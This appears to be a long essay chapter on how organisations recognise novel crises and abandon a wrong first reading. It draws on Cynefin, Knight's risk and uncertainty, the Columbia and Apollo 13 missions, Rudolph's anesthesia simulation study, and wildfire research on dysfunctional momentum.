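Arnold Howitt and Herman Leonard, who teach crisis leadership at Harvard, use a simpler distinction between routine and crisis emergencies. Writing after Hurricane Katrina, they called an emergency routine if its general type was predictable, however dangerous it was, as with a house fire. A crisis emergency contains something significantly new, so existing plans and training may be inadequate or even harmful. The Harvard Gazette (2005) reported Howitt's example of police and firefighters at a bioterror attack, who might die or spread the infection if they charged in as they had been trained to do.

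LoBianco, in an article for the Harvard Kennedy School, explains the three sources of novelty that Howitt and Leonard identify. An event may be unprecedented, as COVID-19 was, though many people first took it for a more familiar kind of outbreak. It may be of a known type but an extreme size, like the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. Or several emergencies may coincide, as when an earthquake and tsunami in Japan in 2011 led to a nuclear disaster. Leaders can rely on plans, expertise and a chain of command in routine emergencies, but in crises they have to improvise and consult people outside their organizations.

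This advice conflicts with Cynefin's advice for the worst situations. Snowden and Boone want leaders in chaos to give orders because there is no time to ask for input, whereas Howitt (2012), in *Catastrophic Disasters*, a presentation based on his work with Leonard, calls for "collaboration, not command." Both may be right at different moments. People in a burning theater need an instruction within seconds, but a government facing a new disease has time to consult. Leaders can't tell which approach to take just from knowing that a situation is new.

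Howitt thinks novelty is hard to recognize. He says it depends on the responders' experience, and they can easily explain it away because it conflicts with what they understand. The hardest cases are emergencies that begin as routine and gradually become something else. By then, organizations have sent people who are good at routine emergencies, and those people may ignore contrary evidence or hesitate to reverse a decision that their careers depend on. *Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) describes a spectrum from routine emergencies to crises, so there may be no sharp break to notice.

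Crises are also rare. Howitt estimates that routine emergencies make up at least 98 percent of what response organizations deal with. Suppose a test identified 90 percent of crises and wrongly flagged 10 percent of routine emergencies. Out of 1,000 emergencies, 20 of them crises, the test would flag 18 crises and 98 routine emergencies, so about five in six of its warnings would be false. Even with this test, which is far more accurate than any framework is likely to be, responders would need a quick way to check each warning before treating the event as a crisis.

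NASA's in-family and out-of-family labels marked much the same distinction that Howitt and Leonard make. The contractor's engineering manager applied the labels correctly to the foam strike, but the mission's managers did not. A good definition of novelty therefore helps only if the people with authority use it.

### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight drew an older distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for situations in which people can calculate the chances or estimate them from many similar cases, and "uncertainty" for situations too unlike any others for people to do either. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows roughly what share will and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Someone launching an entirely new kind of business has no similar cases from which to estimate the chances.

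Knight asks whether people can measure their chances, while Howitt and Leonard ask whether responders have faced this sort of event before. The answers can differ. A coin toss is a measurable risk even to someone who has never seen a coin, and a fire crew can know house fires well but be unable to quantify the chance that a particular floor will collapse.

Knight's distinction can also mislead people who face a new event, because they must first decide which past events resemble it. NASA's safety office made an uncertainty look like a risk when it chose which past foam losses to count and arrived at a 99 percent chance that the foam would stay on. Kaplan, Leonard and Mikes (2020) argue more generally in *Novel Risks* that companies' routine risk management often keeps them from recognizing risks nobody had envisioned.

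### Columbia on the fifth day

On Monday, 20 January 2003, the fifth day of Columbia's flight, people working on the mission knew that a large piece of foam had hit the left wing. They did not know exactly where, and they disagreed about how closely the strike resembled earlier, harmless ones. The engineers had not yet presented their analysis of the strike.

Managers who thought they understood foam strikes could have placed this one in the clear domain. They would then have done more or less what they actually did, which was to sense a strike, categorize it as damage to the tiles and respond by planning repairs after landing.

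Managers who thought that experts could work out the damage from the foam's size, speed and angle would have chosen the complicated domain and asked the engineers what they needed for their analysis. This is probably the best choice, since a collision obeys physical laws. Kurtz and Snowden warn that habits of thought are most dangerous in this domain, because one mistaken assumption can lead to a false conclusion that is hard to trace. The belief that foam was too light to break the wing's front edge was such an assumption. But on Monday nothing distinguished it from the engineers' other assumptions, so a general warning would not have led the managers to it.

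Others might have doubted that anyone could predict the effect of such a large piece of foam, and called the situation complex. They would then have looked for an easy way to probe it, such as taking a picture of the wing in orbit. But Kurtz and Snowden use the complex domain for patterns that arise when many agents interact, which describes NASA better than the foam. Hardly anyone would have chosen the chaotic domain, because nothing on board seemed to be wrong. But a manager who feared a hole in the wing might have told the crew to start saving supplies at once.

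Managers could have defended at least the first three of these choices with what was known on Monday, and each would have led to a different response. The choice depended on how well they thought NASA understood foam, and that was the belief they needed to test.

### The circularity objection

People who use Cynefin to choose how to act must first know which domain they are in. That depends on how cause relates to effect, which they don't know when they face a new kind of event. They have to fill the gap with what they already believe, so they end up with a procedure that fits those beliefs.

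Kurtz and Snowden found that people pull an issue toward the domain where their own abilities count most. People who like stable order want to enforce rules, experts want to do research, and would-be dictators want complete control. The pull seems to get stronger as the issue becomes more important, so people may be least reliable at choosing a domain when the choice matters most. Snowden and Boone list complacency as a danger sign, but complacent people are unlikely to notice it in themselves.

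The field guide's opening questions don't solve the problem either. Columbia's managers could have said they had foreseen foam strikes and had a plan for them, since NASA had been repairing tiles for more than twenty years. Only people who already suspected a different kind of damage would have said there was no plan.

Kurtz and Snowden say Cynefin concerns how people perceive situations, and they distinguish it from frameworks for categorizing things. They can therefore reply that they never meant it to test what a situation really is. In their workshops, a group writes events, decisions and other items related to a problem on sticky notes. The participants agree on examples for the four corners of a large wall and place the remaining notes between them, wherever they seem to belong. They draw the boundaries only after placing the notes, leaving a large confused area in the middle, and argue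 about the notes there until the area shrinks.

The exercise is meant to reveal disagreements and habits people had not noticed. In one workshop, participants had to include accidents in their imagined histories, and those accidents were the only notes in the chaotic corner. One participant said, "We are being complacent, aren't we?" Kurtz and Snowden also warn that people watch where the boss puts things, and they find it useful to have different levels of management do the exercise separately and compare the results.

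This reply is convincing for Kurtz and Snowden's workshops but less so for Snowden and Boone, who tell leaders that they can manage well by "correctly identifying the governing context." Readers who learn Cynefin from Snowden and Boone will reasonably take it for a method of diagnosis.

If somebody had asked Columbia's managers and engineers separately on Monday to place the foam strike on the Cynefin framework, the managers would probably have put it near the clear corner and the engineers nearer the complicated one. Seeing that they disagreed, they might have agreed that for now it belonged in the middle, where Snowden and Boone advise people to divide a problem into parts. Repairing tiles after landing was a clear problem, and calculating the damage from a given impact was a complicated one. Nobody knew where the foam had hit, but a picture might have shown them.

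But people at NASA had already disagreed about whether the strike was in-family, and the disagreement changed nothing because no rule required the managers to resolve it. The exercise would also have missed the most serious error, because managers and engineers both believed that foam would not break the front edge of the wing. They would have put that belief in the same place and had nothing to discuss.

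### Checking without choosing a domain

People can make a check that disrupts little without first agreeing on which domain they are in. Let *p* be the chance that the wing was badly damaged, and *r* the chance that a picture would reveal the damage in time to save the crew. If *V* is the value of saving the crew and *C* is the value of what is given up to take the picture, the picture is worth taking when *p* × *r* × *V* is greater than *C*. Even if *p* were only one in 100 and *r* one in ten, a picture would offer one chance in 1,000 of saving seven lives, which would surely justify interrupting some experiments.

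Managers and engineers could have disagreed widely about *p* and still agreed to take the picture. But Ham believed that nobody could do much about a damaged wing, which amounted to setting *r* close to zero. She could have corrected that estimate by asking someone to look for a possible rescue, but Cynefin's domains would not have prompted her to ask.

Because most alarms are false, it also helps to use checks that take few resources, so that people can make many of them. This is good advice, but people can follow it without sorting situations into Cynefin's five domains.

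### Does Cynefin improve decisions?

Kurtz and Snowden write that the framework's value lies less in logical argument or empirical verification than in its effect on the people who use it. But researchers could measure that effect by checking whether those people make better decisions. Kurtz and Snowden's evidence comes from their own workshops, nearly all of which ended with participants saying they were surprised by what they had found. Snowden and Boone mention hundreds of applications, including work for the American defense research agency DARPA and the government of Singapore. None of this evidence compares people who used Cynefin with people who did not, and participants can be surprised by an exercise without making better decisions afterward.

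In his foreword to the field guide, Stephen Quest, the head of the Joint Research Centre, says that hearing Snowden speak in 2010 inspired him, but that he had trouble seeing how to use the ideas in public administration. Over the next several years he took a course, ran a pilot project and got into the habit of asking whether a problem was simple, complicated or complex. He found the question helpful, but called this "a very superficial use of a far more sophisticated toolkit." Quest still recommends Cynefin. His is only one administrator's experience, but it suggests that the labels are much easier to adopt than the methods meant to go with them.

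A fair test of the framework would start by giving many people the same descriptions of unfolding events and checking whether they independently choose the same domains. They might not agree even on the developers' own examples. In the film *Apollo 13*, engineers improvise a solution from the materials the astronauts have on board. Snowden and Boone call this situation complex because nobody knows beforehand what will work. Someone else could call it complicated because the engineers are experts with a definite technical problem.

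Researchers could give groups a case like Columbia's without revealing the ending. Some groups would use Cynefin, while others would spend the same time in ordinary discussion or listing what would prove them wrong. The useful measure would be how many groups of each kind requested images of the possible damage. The researchers would also have to include cases in which the foam strike was harmless, and count how often each kind of group requested an expensive check that wasn't needed.

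## How did Apollo 13's controllers abandon their first reading?

Shortly after nine in the evening, Houston time, on 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13. The spacecraft was about 178,000 nautical miles from Earth, on its way to the Moon. At first, the flight controllers in Houston thought their instruments were faulty. Within an hour they had given up that explanation and stopped planning for a landing. The three astronauts came home alive.

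NASA recorded what the controllers said to one another, so the evidence is better than for Mann Gulch, where most of the witnesses died, or for Klein's fire officers, who described their decisions from memory. *Day 3, part 2* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2015) combines the crew's radio conversations with the flight director's loop, the voice channel the controllers used among themselves. NASA's *Report of Apollo 13 Review Board* (1970), published two months after the accident, explains most of the instructions the controllers gave. The recordings capture only what people said aloud, but hindsight could not affect what they said because they did not yet know how the flight would end.

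James Lovell, Jack Swigert and Fred Haise were living in the command module, the only part of the spacecraft that could survive re-entry. The service module behind it held the main engine, two oxygen tanks, and three fuel cells that made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen. The lander was docked at the front. If the service module lost its oxygen, the crew would lose their electricity too.

### Why faulty instruments were a sensible explanation

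The crew heard a bang about 90 seconds after Swigert switched on the fans that stirred oxygen tank 2. In Houston, one controller saw that the onboard computer had restarted, and another noticed that the main antenna had changed its beam. The crew reported low voltage on one of the two main power lines. A minute after the explosion, Sy Liebergot, the controller responsible for electricity and life support, told flight director Gene Kranz that he had "some instrumentation funnies" and wanted to add them up.

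Several of the numbers on the controller's screen looked impossible. Some were above 100 percent of full scale and others were below zero, according to *Report of Mission Events Panel* (Smith, Williams and colleagues, 1970). Telemetry, the stream of measurements radioed to Earth, had just stopped for 1.8 seconds. The quantity gauge in tank 2 had failed nine hours earlier, and the crew had already had trouble with the antenna and with sensors for suit pressure and drinking water.

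The systems that seemed to be failing were also supposed to be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that three independent systems each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. The chance of all three failing in the same hour would be one in a billion, so a single electronic fault that garbled their readings would be a better explanation even if it were very unlikely. This reasoning is sound as long as the systems really are independent, but an explosion could damage them all at once. Nobody suggests an explosion in the published exchanges from the first 15 minutes.

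The controllers were also partly right to suspect the instruments. The explosion had damaged some sensors or their wiring, and when the power line failed, some of the equipment that prepared measurements for transmission stopped working. So they had to work out which of the strange numbers were true.

### What counted against it

Haise mentioned "a pretty large bang" just over a minute after it happened. But he then suggested that the jolt had rocked the sensor in tank 2, so the best evidence of real damage became an explanation for a bad reading. At about the same time, while Houston was checking its instruments, the crew started closing the hatches to the lander because they feared a meteor might have hit it and made a hole.

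Three minutes after the explosion, Lovell read out indicators showing that several valves in the thruster system had closed. Valves of this kind had closed on earlier flights when something jolted the spacecraft hard. Woods and colleagues think everyone should have realized from this that the bang was not small.

After six minutes, Haise reported that no hydrogen or oxygen was reaching two of the three fuel cells. Kranz asked, "Are we looking at instrumentation or have we got a real problem, or what?" Nobody could say. A minute later he asked Liebergot what they had in the spacecraft that was good.

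Liebergot could check whether the readings were real by comparing them. One main power line was at 25 volts, which was low but made sense because fuel cell 2 was supplying 53 amps, close to its limit. One of the alternating-current lines was dead, as expected, because the main line that fed it was dead. A fault in a single sensor would not have produced this pattern. Liebergot called the reading from the working line "bonafide."

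Houston then asked the crew to read two fuel cell pressures from an onboard meter, and they did so in less than a minute and a half. One pressure was about 9 pounds per square inch instead of 62.5, and the other was zero instead of 53. According to NASA, these readings matched the numbers on the ground and so did not help the controllers understand the situation. The match made a transmission error less likely, but the onboard meter used the same sensors that the controllers doubted.

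Fourteen minutes after the explosion, Lovell reported that the gauge for tank 2 was reading zero. Liebergot blamed the dead power line that fed the gauge. Lovell accepted that, then said he could see the spacecraft venting "a gas of some sort" into space.

Kranz told everybody to think about what they might be venting, and began asking the controllers one by one. Bad instruments could explain a gauge reading zero, but not a cloud of gas outside the window. About 15 minutes later, the people tracking the spacecraft confirmed that it was drifting off course.

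John Aaron, another engineer who knew these systems well, reached the same conclusion at home. According to an account from Oxford University Press (2020), a colleague phoned him because the data seemed too extreme to be real. Aaron asked for the readings one instrument at a time, then said, "That's not an instrumentation problem." He later thought that being away from the control center had helped him see the whole pattern. The account is a recollection and doesn't give the exact time of the call, so it is hard to tell how much he influenced the others.

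The gas and the change of course were especially useful because neither was observed through the sensors in doubt. The bang was also independent of those sensors, and people knew about it from the beginning, but it indicated little about the extent of the damage. Aaron's conclusion shows that the telemetry could also be convincing if someone looked at how the numbers fitted together.

### How long did it take?

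Smith, Williams and colleagues write that the controllers spent the first three or four minutes checking their readings and looking for a fault in the instruments. From the voice loop, they seem to have suspected the instruments for longer. Kranz was still asking about a fault in them after six minutes, and Liebergot was still explaining away the zero reading for tank 2 after fourteen.

After half an hour, Houston had the crew restore power to the sensors in tank 2 so that the controllers could use its temperature to check the zero pressure reading. NASA found that the extreme seriousness of the situation became clear only then, when tank 2 showed empty and the pressure in tank 1 was also falling. Forty-eight minutes after the explosion, Liebergot told Kranz that they had better think about using the lander.

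The controllers took about 14 minutes to accept that something was escaping, 30 to see that they might lose all their oxygen, and 48 to begin preparing for that loss. They also kept checking their readings. Glynn Lunney's shift took over from Kranz's after about 70 minutes, and Lunney soon asked whether the pressure reading could be wrong. His controller replied that the temperature was falling too. By then, the controllers were asking this question to test the new explanation before taking a step they could not reverse.

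The controllers never found out during the crisis what had caused the leak, but to save the crew they needed to know only that the oxygen was being lost and could not be recovered. They first suspected that it was escaping through fuel cell 3, and then through fuel cell 1. More than an hour and a half after the explosion, they had the crew turn on the fans in tank 2, although the tank was no longer intact. The crew saw the damage only a few hours before landing, when they released the service module and found that a whole panel had blown off.

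### Acting before they knew

Less than two minutes after Lovell saw the gas, Kranz told the controllers to keep cool. He reminded them that the lander was still attached and could be used for much of the trip home, and he warned them to protect the power they had left. "Let's solve the problem but let's not make it any worse by guessing," he said.

The controllers kept acting, but for the next half hour they mostly chose steps that were safe whether or not the readings were accurate. Later steps carried more risk.

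| Action | Minutes after the explosion | If the readings were false | If the oxygen was really escaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect fuel cell 1 from its power line | 14 | The crew could reconnect it | It was giving no power anyway |
| Switch off equipment to save 10 amps | 21 | The crew could switch it on again | The last fuel cell could carry the load |
| Close off a small oxygen tank in the command module | 42 | The crew could reopen it | They would have oxygen for re-entry |
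| Heat oxygen tank 1 to raise its pressure | 45 | The heaters would use some power | The tank would empty faster |
| Close the valves that fed fuel cell 3 | 66 | They would give up the landing for nothing | The leak might stop |

Such a step could look wrong to someone with a different goal. When Liebergot asked to close off the small tank, Kranz, who was thinking about keeping the last fuel cell running, said he didn't understand. Liebergot explained that the fuel cell drew on the tanks in the service module, while the small tank was in the command module and the crew would need it for re-entry. Kranz agreed within seconds.

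Heating tank 1 was a mistake if the tank was leaking. Woods and colleagues point out that the heaters could raise the pressure only briefly and would drive out the remaining oxygen. By then the controllers were fairly sure they were losing oxygen, but they still hoped to save the fuel cells. Since the tank was going to empty anyway, they lost some time at most by heating it.

Closing the valves to fuel cell 3 would shut it down for good and rule out a landing, because nobody could restart a fuel cell in flight and the mission rules did not allow a landing with only two. Haise repeated the instruction to check that he had heard it correctly. The cell had produced nothing for an hour, so the controllers were giving up little except the hope of reviving it. When the pressure continued to fall, they had the crew close off fuel cell 1 as well, and the crew asked for one last confirmation before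 doing so.

### From a Moon landing to a lifeboat

The controllers had to change their minds a second time, about what the flight was for. After 16 minutes Kranz had mentioned the lander as a way home, and after 34 Haise raised the possibility of using its supplies. After 50 minutes Kranz asked how little power would keep people alive in it. Six minutes later, without waiting to find out whether the main engine worked, he told the trajectory controllers to assume they could not use it and to plan a return around the Moon using the lander's engine.

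The crew heard this officially about an hour and a half after the explosion. According to *Day 3, part 3* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019), Jack Lousma, the astronaut who spoke to the crew from Houston, said the oxygen was "slowly going to zero" and that people there were starting to think about the lander as a lifeboat. Swigert replied, "That's what we're thinking about, too."

The idea was familiar to both sides. NASA had been planning since at least 1963 for the lander's engine to push both docked spacecraft, and the flight plan on board included procedures for doing so. By August 1968, before anyone had flown to the Moon, engineers had also described in detail how a crew could live in the lander on the way home. Lunney and some of his team had rehearsed related emergencies in simulations for the three previous missions.

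None of these plans quite fit. The 1968 plan assumed that the crew would move to the lander after passing the Moon, which was still almost a day away. The simulations covered a lander whose crew had already returned from the surface to lunar orbit. The checklists on board covered a normal landing or an engine burn, and the full sequence for starting up the lander was 59 pages long. When Lunney asked for something simple in the crew's paperwork, his controller said there was nothing, though the team had some procedures on the ground.

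The lander also normally needed electricity from the command module to start, but the power line that carried it had failed. The controllers read the crew a special procedure that used the lander's own batteries, and Haise had its power on 107 minutes after the explosion. The controllers then sent the crew to four of the 59 pages. These shortcuts caused at least one error. They left out a circuit breaker, so for some minutes neither spacecraft could control which way it was pointing.

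*Day 3, part 5* (Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues, 2019) points out that the lander, built to support two men for less than two days, now had to keep three alive for four. It did not carry enough lithium hydroxide, the chemical that removes carbon dioxide from the air, so engineers devised a way to pass the lander's air through the command module's filters. This is the improvisation that Snowden and Boone cite from the film.

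Power was equally tight. The lander's six batteries held 2,192 amp-hours when full. The controllers had planned to run the lander on 17 amps after the second of four engine burns, but the crew managed with about 12 by turning off nearly everything, including most of the displays. At 12 amps, a full set of batteries would last about 183 hours. This left a margin, even though the crew had used more power at the start and needed the batteries for most of four days, but they couldn't have kept the lander running normally for that long. Saving electricity also saved water, which the lander used to cool its equipment. The second burn shortened the trip by about nine hours, and the crew splashed down 87 hours after the explosion.

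### The tank had given trouble before

In October 1968, workers were removing the tank from another Apollo spacecraft when its shelf fell about two inches. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, reports that the manufacturer analyzed the incident and concluded that nothing was damaged. The tank passed further tests, none of which used liquid oxygen, and went into Apollo 13.

On 16 March 1970, during a countdown rehearsal, the tank would not empty properly. The fall may have loosened a tube used to fill and drain it, though the Review Board considered damage from the fall unlikely. Eleven days later, technicians decided to boil off the remaining oxygen with the tank's own heaters. This emptied the tank but did not explain why it had failed to drain.

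Switches inside the tank, made for the spacecraft's 28 volts, should have turned off the heaters at 80 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA had changed the supply at the launch pad to 65 volts, but the firm that made the switches had missed the change, and the higher voltage welded the switches shut. The heaters ran for eight hours and brought the inside of the tank to about 1,000 degrees, which cracked the insulation on the fan wires. A technician was reportedly watching a gauge to make sure the temperature did not pass 80 degrees, but the gauge could not show anything higher.

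Three days later they heated the tank again. On 13 April, Liebergot asked for an extra stir to get a better estimate of the oxygen, because the quantity gauge in tank 2 had failed. When Swigert turned on the fans, the damaged wires sparked and started a fire inside the tank.

The crisis therefore began about two weeks before launch, when people on the launch pad misjudged an anomaly. They trusted a gauge that looked normal but was wrong, and there was no bang to alert them. During the flight, controllers distrusted readings that looked impossible, though several were right. Both groups relied on what they expected the equipment to do.

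*Review and Analysis of Apollo 13 Accident* notes that essentially identical tanks had worked on every crewed flight from Apollo 7 to Apollo 12. Unlike Apollo 13's tank, they had not spent eight hours at 1,000 degrees, so their record was little evidence of how it would perform. Edgar Cortright, who led the Review Board, blamed an unusual combination of mistakes and a "somewhat deficient and unforgiving design" (quoted in NASA's *50 Years Ago*).

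### How good a model is it?

NASA's board called the flight a near disaster, saved only by the performance of the crew and the people on the ground. They did perform well, but they also had advantages that people facing a new kind of event often lack. The explosion made a noise, set off alarms and disabled equipment within minutes. Even if Liebergot had kept his first explanation, the falling pressure would soon have forced him to reconsider. The lander was also full of supplies and still attached. If the tank had exploded on the way home from a completed landing, the crew would already have discarded the lander.

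The slow start probably did little harm. NASA concluded that nobody could have repaired the electrical system, however quickly they understood the problem. They could only save what they would need for re-entry and start the lander in time, so their success is weak evidence of whether 14 minutes was fast or slow.

A longer delay in starting the lander could have done much more harm. Fifty-four minutes after the explosion, Liebergot estimated that tank 1 would reach its minimum useful pressure in an hour and 54 minutes. The tank reached that pressure almost an hour sooner than he estimated. The last fuel cell stopped supplying current 140 minutes after the explosion, about 25 minutes before the crew finished moving control to the lander and shut down the command module. A battery they needed for re-entry covered the gap, and they later recharged it from the lander. If the leak had been slightly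 faster, the same decisions would have looked dangerously slow, so the crew's survival doesn't show that everything the controllers did was good practice.

### Apollo 13 and Columbia

Apollo 13's controllers had much stronger cues than Columbia's managers did. Columbia flew normally after the foam hit it, and its managers received no new sign of damage until re-entry. They would have had to look for a reason to doubt their first explanation, while the Apollo controllers did not have to be especially open-minded to notice that theirs was failing.

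Checking was also easier for the Apollo controllers. They could ask the crew to read a meter and have the answer in about a minute, without first proving that something was wrong. Columbia's engineers needed outside help to get the pictures they wanted, partly because Columbia lacked the robot arm that Atlantis had used in 1988, and partly because its managers chose not to drop their demand for proof.

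The people in charge of the two missions also had different beliefs about rescue. Kranz talked about a way home before he knew what was wrong, so even bad news about the damage would have been useful to him. Such news would have been of little use to Linda Ham, because she saw no hope for a badly damaged shuttle. Engineers had spent years considering Apollo's lander as a lifeboat, but during Columbia's flight nobody looked for a way to rescue the crew.

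We can't tell from two flights which difference mattered most. The strong cues are probably enough to explain why the Apollo controllers changed their minds, since people with no hope of rescue would still have noticed a dead power line and a cloud of gas. The effort of checking and whether people believe rescue is possible matter more when the cues are weak, as they were on Columbia. Nothing was visibly going wrong, so Columbia's managers would have learned of the damage only if someone had thought it worth the trouble to look.

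## What helps a group drop a wrong reading in time?

To learn more than they can from Apollo 13 and Columbia, researchers can give many people the same problem and compare those who solve it with those who don't. Jenny Rudolph, who studies medical simulation at Harvard, did this with 39 advanced anesthesia trainees. Each faced the same emergency in a mock operating room, with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient.

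### Thirty-nine doctors and a blocked tube

*The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) describes a case in which a doctor takes over the anesthesia of a 29-year-old woman who urgently needs her appendix out. Her blood oxygen starts to fall because too little air is reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too small a dose of the paralyzing drug could explain this, but some piece of evidence contradicts each of them. The real cause is mucus in the breathing tube, which lets some air through but not enough to keep her alive.

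Rudolph recorded what the doctors said about their diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and reviewed the video with them afterward. She sorted the doctors into four groups.

| Group | Doctors | Fixed the breathing problem | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favorite | Treatment steps per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
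| Wandering | 17 | 0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 |

The fixated doctors clearly showed fixation error. They considered nearly three other diagnoses on average, but they kept returning to the first plausible diagnosis and often repeated the same step of its treatment.

The wandering doctors failed even though they followed the usual advice for fixation, which is to consider more possibilities. They thought of more diagnoses than the doctors who succeeded, but dropped each one before testing it enough to know whether it was right. They also outnumbered the fixated doctors, which is surprising because fixation gets much more attention.

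If success were unrelated to a doctor's group, all seven successful doctors would land among the nine adaptive ones by chance about once in 427,000 tries. The main reason for caution is that Rudolph sorted the doctors after seeing what they did. She defined the adaptive group partly by its use of several treatment steps, so the last column of the table is partly true by definition. Knowing who had fixed the problem could also have influenced how she classified the doubtful cases.

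The doctors worked with staff around them, but the study measured individual diagnosis, not group diagnosis. The fault was also fairly common, and the doctors had learned about it in training, so they already had a suitable frame and needed to recall it.

### Why a treatment is also a test

In emergency medicine, doctors often follow a standard sequence of steps that mixes treatments with tests. A doctor who suspects asthma treats the patient for it and watches her oxygen level. If the level doesn't recover, that is evidence against asthma. A doctor who suspects a blocked tube can try to pass something down it. Doctors get this evidence only by acting on a diagnosis, and they usually need more than one step, because the first treatment may have been too weak or may not have had time to work.

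This explains how both large groups failed. Fixated doctors learn little from repeating a step, while wandering doctors move on before the evidence arrives and then have to start the next sequence from the beginning.

Morrison and colleagues built a computer model to show how these habits interact. The model gives the doctor's leading diagnosis a plausibility between 0 and 1, starting at 0.5. As the doctor completes steps, they produce cues that support a correct diagnosis and count against a wrong one. But the more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the doctor gives to new cues. Meanwhile, the patient does not improve, so an alternative slowly gains plausibility. When it overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts on its steps.

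In the main runs of the simulation, the doctor's first three diagnoses were wrong, the fourth was right, and any later ones were wrong. The researchers changed only how strongly belief in a diagnosis reduced how much weight the doctor gave new cues. When the effect was strong, the doctor never got past the first diagnosis. When it was weak, the doctor quickly rejected the first three, reached the right one, and rejected that too, because the confirming cues came too slowly. At a moderate strength, the doctor gave up the wrong diagnoses and kept the right one.

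A little stubbornness was therefore useful, and so was speed. The researchers took the simulated doctor who wandered between diagnoses and varied how long treatment steps took, from 1 to 16 minutes. The doctor settled on the correct diagnosis in the faster runs but rejected it in the slower ones. Somebody who needs a lot of evidence can still succeed by collecting it quickly. The published version of the model, *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving* (2009), keeps the conclusion that confirmation bias, usually regarded as a fault, can help people solve such problems.

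The model shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that it is true. Its builders designed it to reproduce the groups Rudolph had already found, and they acknowledge having too little data and too many ways to model the doctors' behavior. They could also have produced fixation by making new ideas come more slowly.

Their warning that training people to avoid fixation may turn some of them into wanderers is still worth taking seriously. The risk may be higher if they are inexperienced, or if the problem is new, the stakes are high and information arrives slowly. Those conditions are common in an unprecedented crisis, where a group might keep proposing new theories without testing any.

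The doctors also reasoned differently from Klein's fire officers, who mostly reported considering one option at a time. More than half of the doctors compared diagnoses side by side, as they had been trained to. Morrison and colleagues think Klein's description suits experts for whom a wrong diagnosis has serious consequences, such as a commander who tests a diagnosis by sending people into a building that may collapse. When tests are easy and people lack the experience to recognize the pattern, it makes more sense to keep two or three diagnoses in mind and look for evidence that separates them.

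### Changing a diagnosis while doing the job

Marlys Christianson, a management scholar at the University of Toronto, gave 19 teams of emergency department staff the same simulated patient and the same broken piece of equipment. In *More and Less Effective Updating* (2019), she used video to analyze how each team revised its understanding as new cues appeared.

The more effective teams kept watching the patient, interpreted changes quickly and checked them with one another. When something looked wrong, they investigated, thought of an explanation, tested it soon and watched the result. They found and corrected the fault before it did serious harm. The less effective teams overlooked or misread cues, often didn't check them with anyone, and were slow to test any explanation they had.

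Caring for the patient often delayed the teams, but it was their job, and a team that abandoned it to inspect the equipment might have done worse. Christianson concludes that a team has to treat the patient and keep its understanding of the situation up to date at the same time. A demanding task can absorb everybody, leaving nobody to notice that the treatment isn't working.

Linda Ham had a similar problem over days rather than minutes, because she was managing Columbia's flight while preparing for the next one.

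Every team met the same fault, so the differences among them can't come from some teams having an easier problem. But they could come from skill. An experienced team may both talk more about what it sees and recognize broken equipment sooner, in which case telling a weaker team to talk more might not help it much. Teams that noticed the fault early also had more to discuss. Christianson observed the teams without assigning them different ways of working, so her study can't separate these possibilities.

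### Noticing is not enough

In May 2000, a crew in New Mexico was deliberately burning 300 acres of overgrown land at Bandelier National Monument. One small patch of flame kept flaring up after the firefighters thought they had put it out. It eventually escaped and became the Cerro Grande fire, which forced 18,000 people from their homes and burned some 47,000 acres. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning When to Stop Momentum* uses this fire to introduce "dysfunctional momentum," in which people keep working toward their original goal without reconsidering it, despite cues that they should change course.

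In *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, Barton and Sutcliffe (2009) interviewed 28 people involved in fighting wildland fires to learn how people redirect work that is already under way. They found that people changed course after deliberately re-evaluating the situation, and that noticing early warning signs was necessary but not sufficient. It also seemed to matter whether people voiced their concerns and actively looked for other points of view.

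If a firefighter keeps a concern to himself, it can't change the plan of a leader who doesn't share it. Once he says it, somebody has to answer, and answering well requires rethinking what the fire is doing. Lower-status firefighters often stayed quiet even when they felt strongly that the crew should do something else. Institutional pressure and self-interest also affected whether a crew changed direction.

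Barton, Sutcliffe and colleagues report in *Performing Under Uncertainty* that some of the firefighters interviewed had moved from the ground to a higher place to see the fire differently. Others asked people with different expertise or experience. Either way, they had two accounts of the same fire, and any disagreement gave them a reason to re-examine their assumptions.

Rodney Rocha's unsent e-mail about Columbia fits these findings closely, though he had already asked for images without success. Leaders also have to want to hear the concern, so Barton and colleagues gave leaders a separate part in their follow-up study.

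For that study, published in 2015, they surveyed federal wildland firefighters in the United States by telephone, aiming for 700 interviews. People answered questions about their most recent fire, usually one within the previous two or three months. The researchers expected better performance where frontline staff looked for things that didn't fit and avoided explaining them away too soon, and where leaders asked to hear about problems and differing views. They report strong support for both predictions.

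The survey reached far more people than the interviews, but its respondents already knew how their fire had turned out when they described how alert the crew had been. After a fire that went well, they may remember the crew as more watchful, and the leader as more willing to listen, than they were. The interviews have the same problem. Neither study shows how often someone voiced a concern and stopped a plan that was working.

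Barton and Sutcliffe also appear to disagree with Rudolph's results about action. In MIT Sloan Management Review, they list too much emphasis on action and decisiveness among the causes of dysfunctional momentum, whereas Rudolph's doctors mostly failed by taking too few steps. The difference lies in what the action can reveal. A doctor's next step partly tested the diagnosis, so the doctor could learn something if the patient didn't improve. A crew burning off undergrowth was carrying out a plan, and could make good progress on it while the fire became more dangerous. *The Need for Midcourse Corrections*, in strategy+business, recommends that leaders arrange deliberate interruptions instead of waiting for something to go wrong. Interruptions would help the fire crew, but they might hurt a doctor who is already inclined to wander between diagnoses.

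### When the test confirms the wrong answer

In the computer model, a wrong diagnosis always produces evidence against itself. In New York in 1999, a laboratory test did the opposite.

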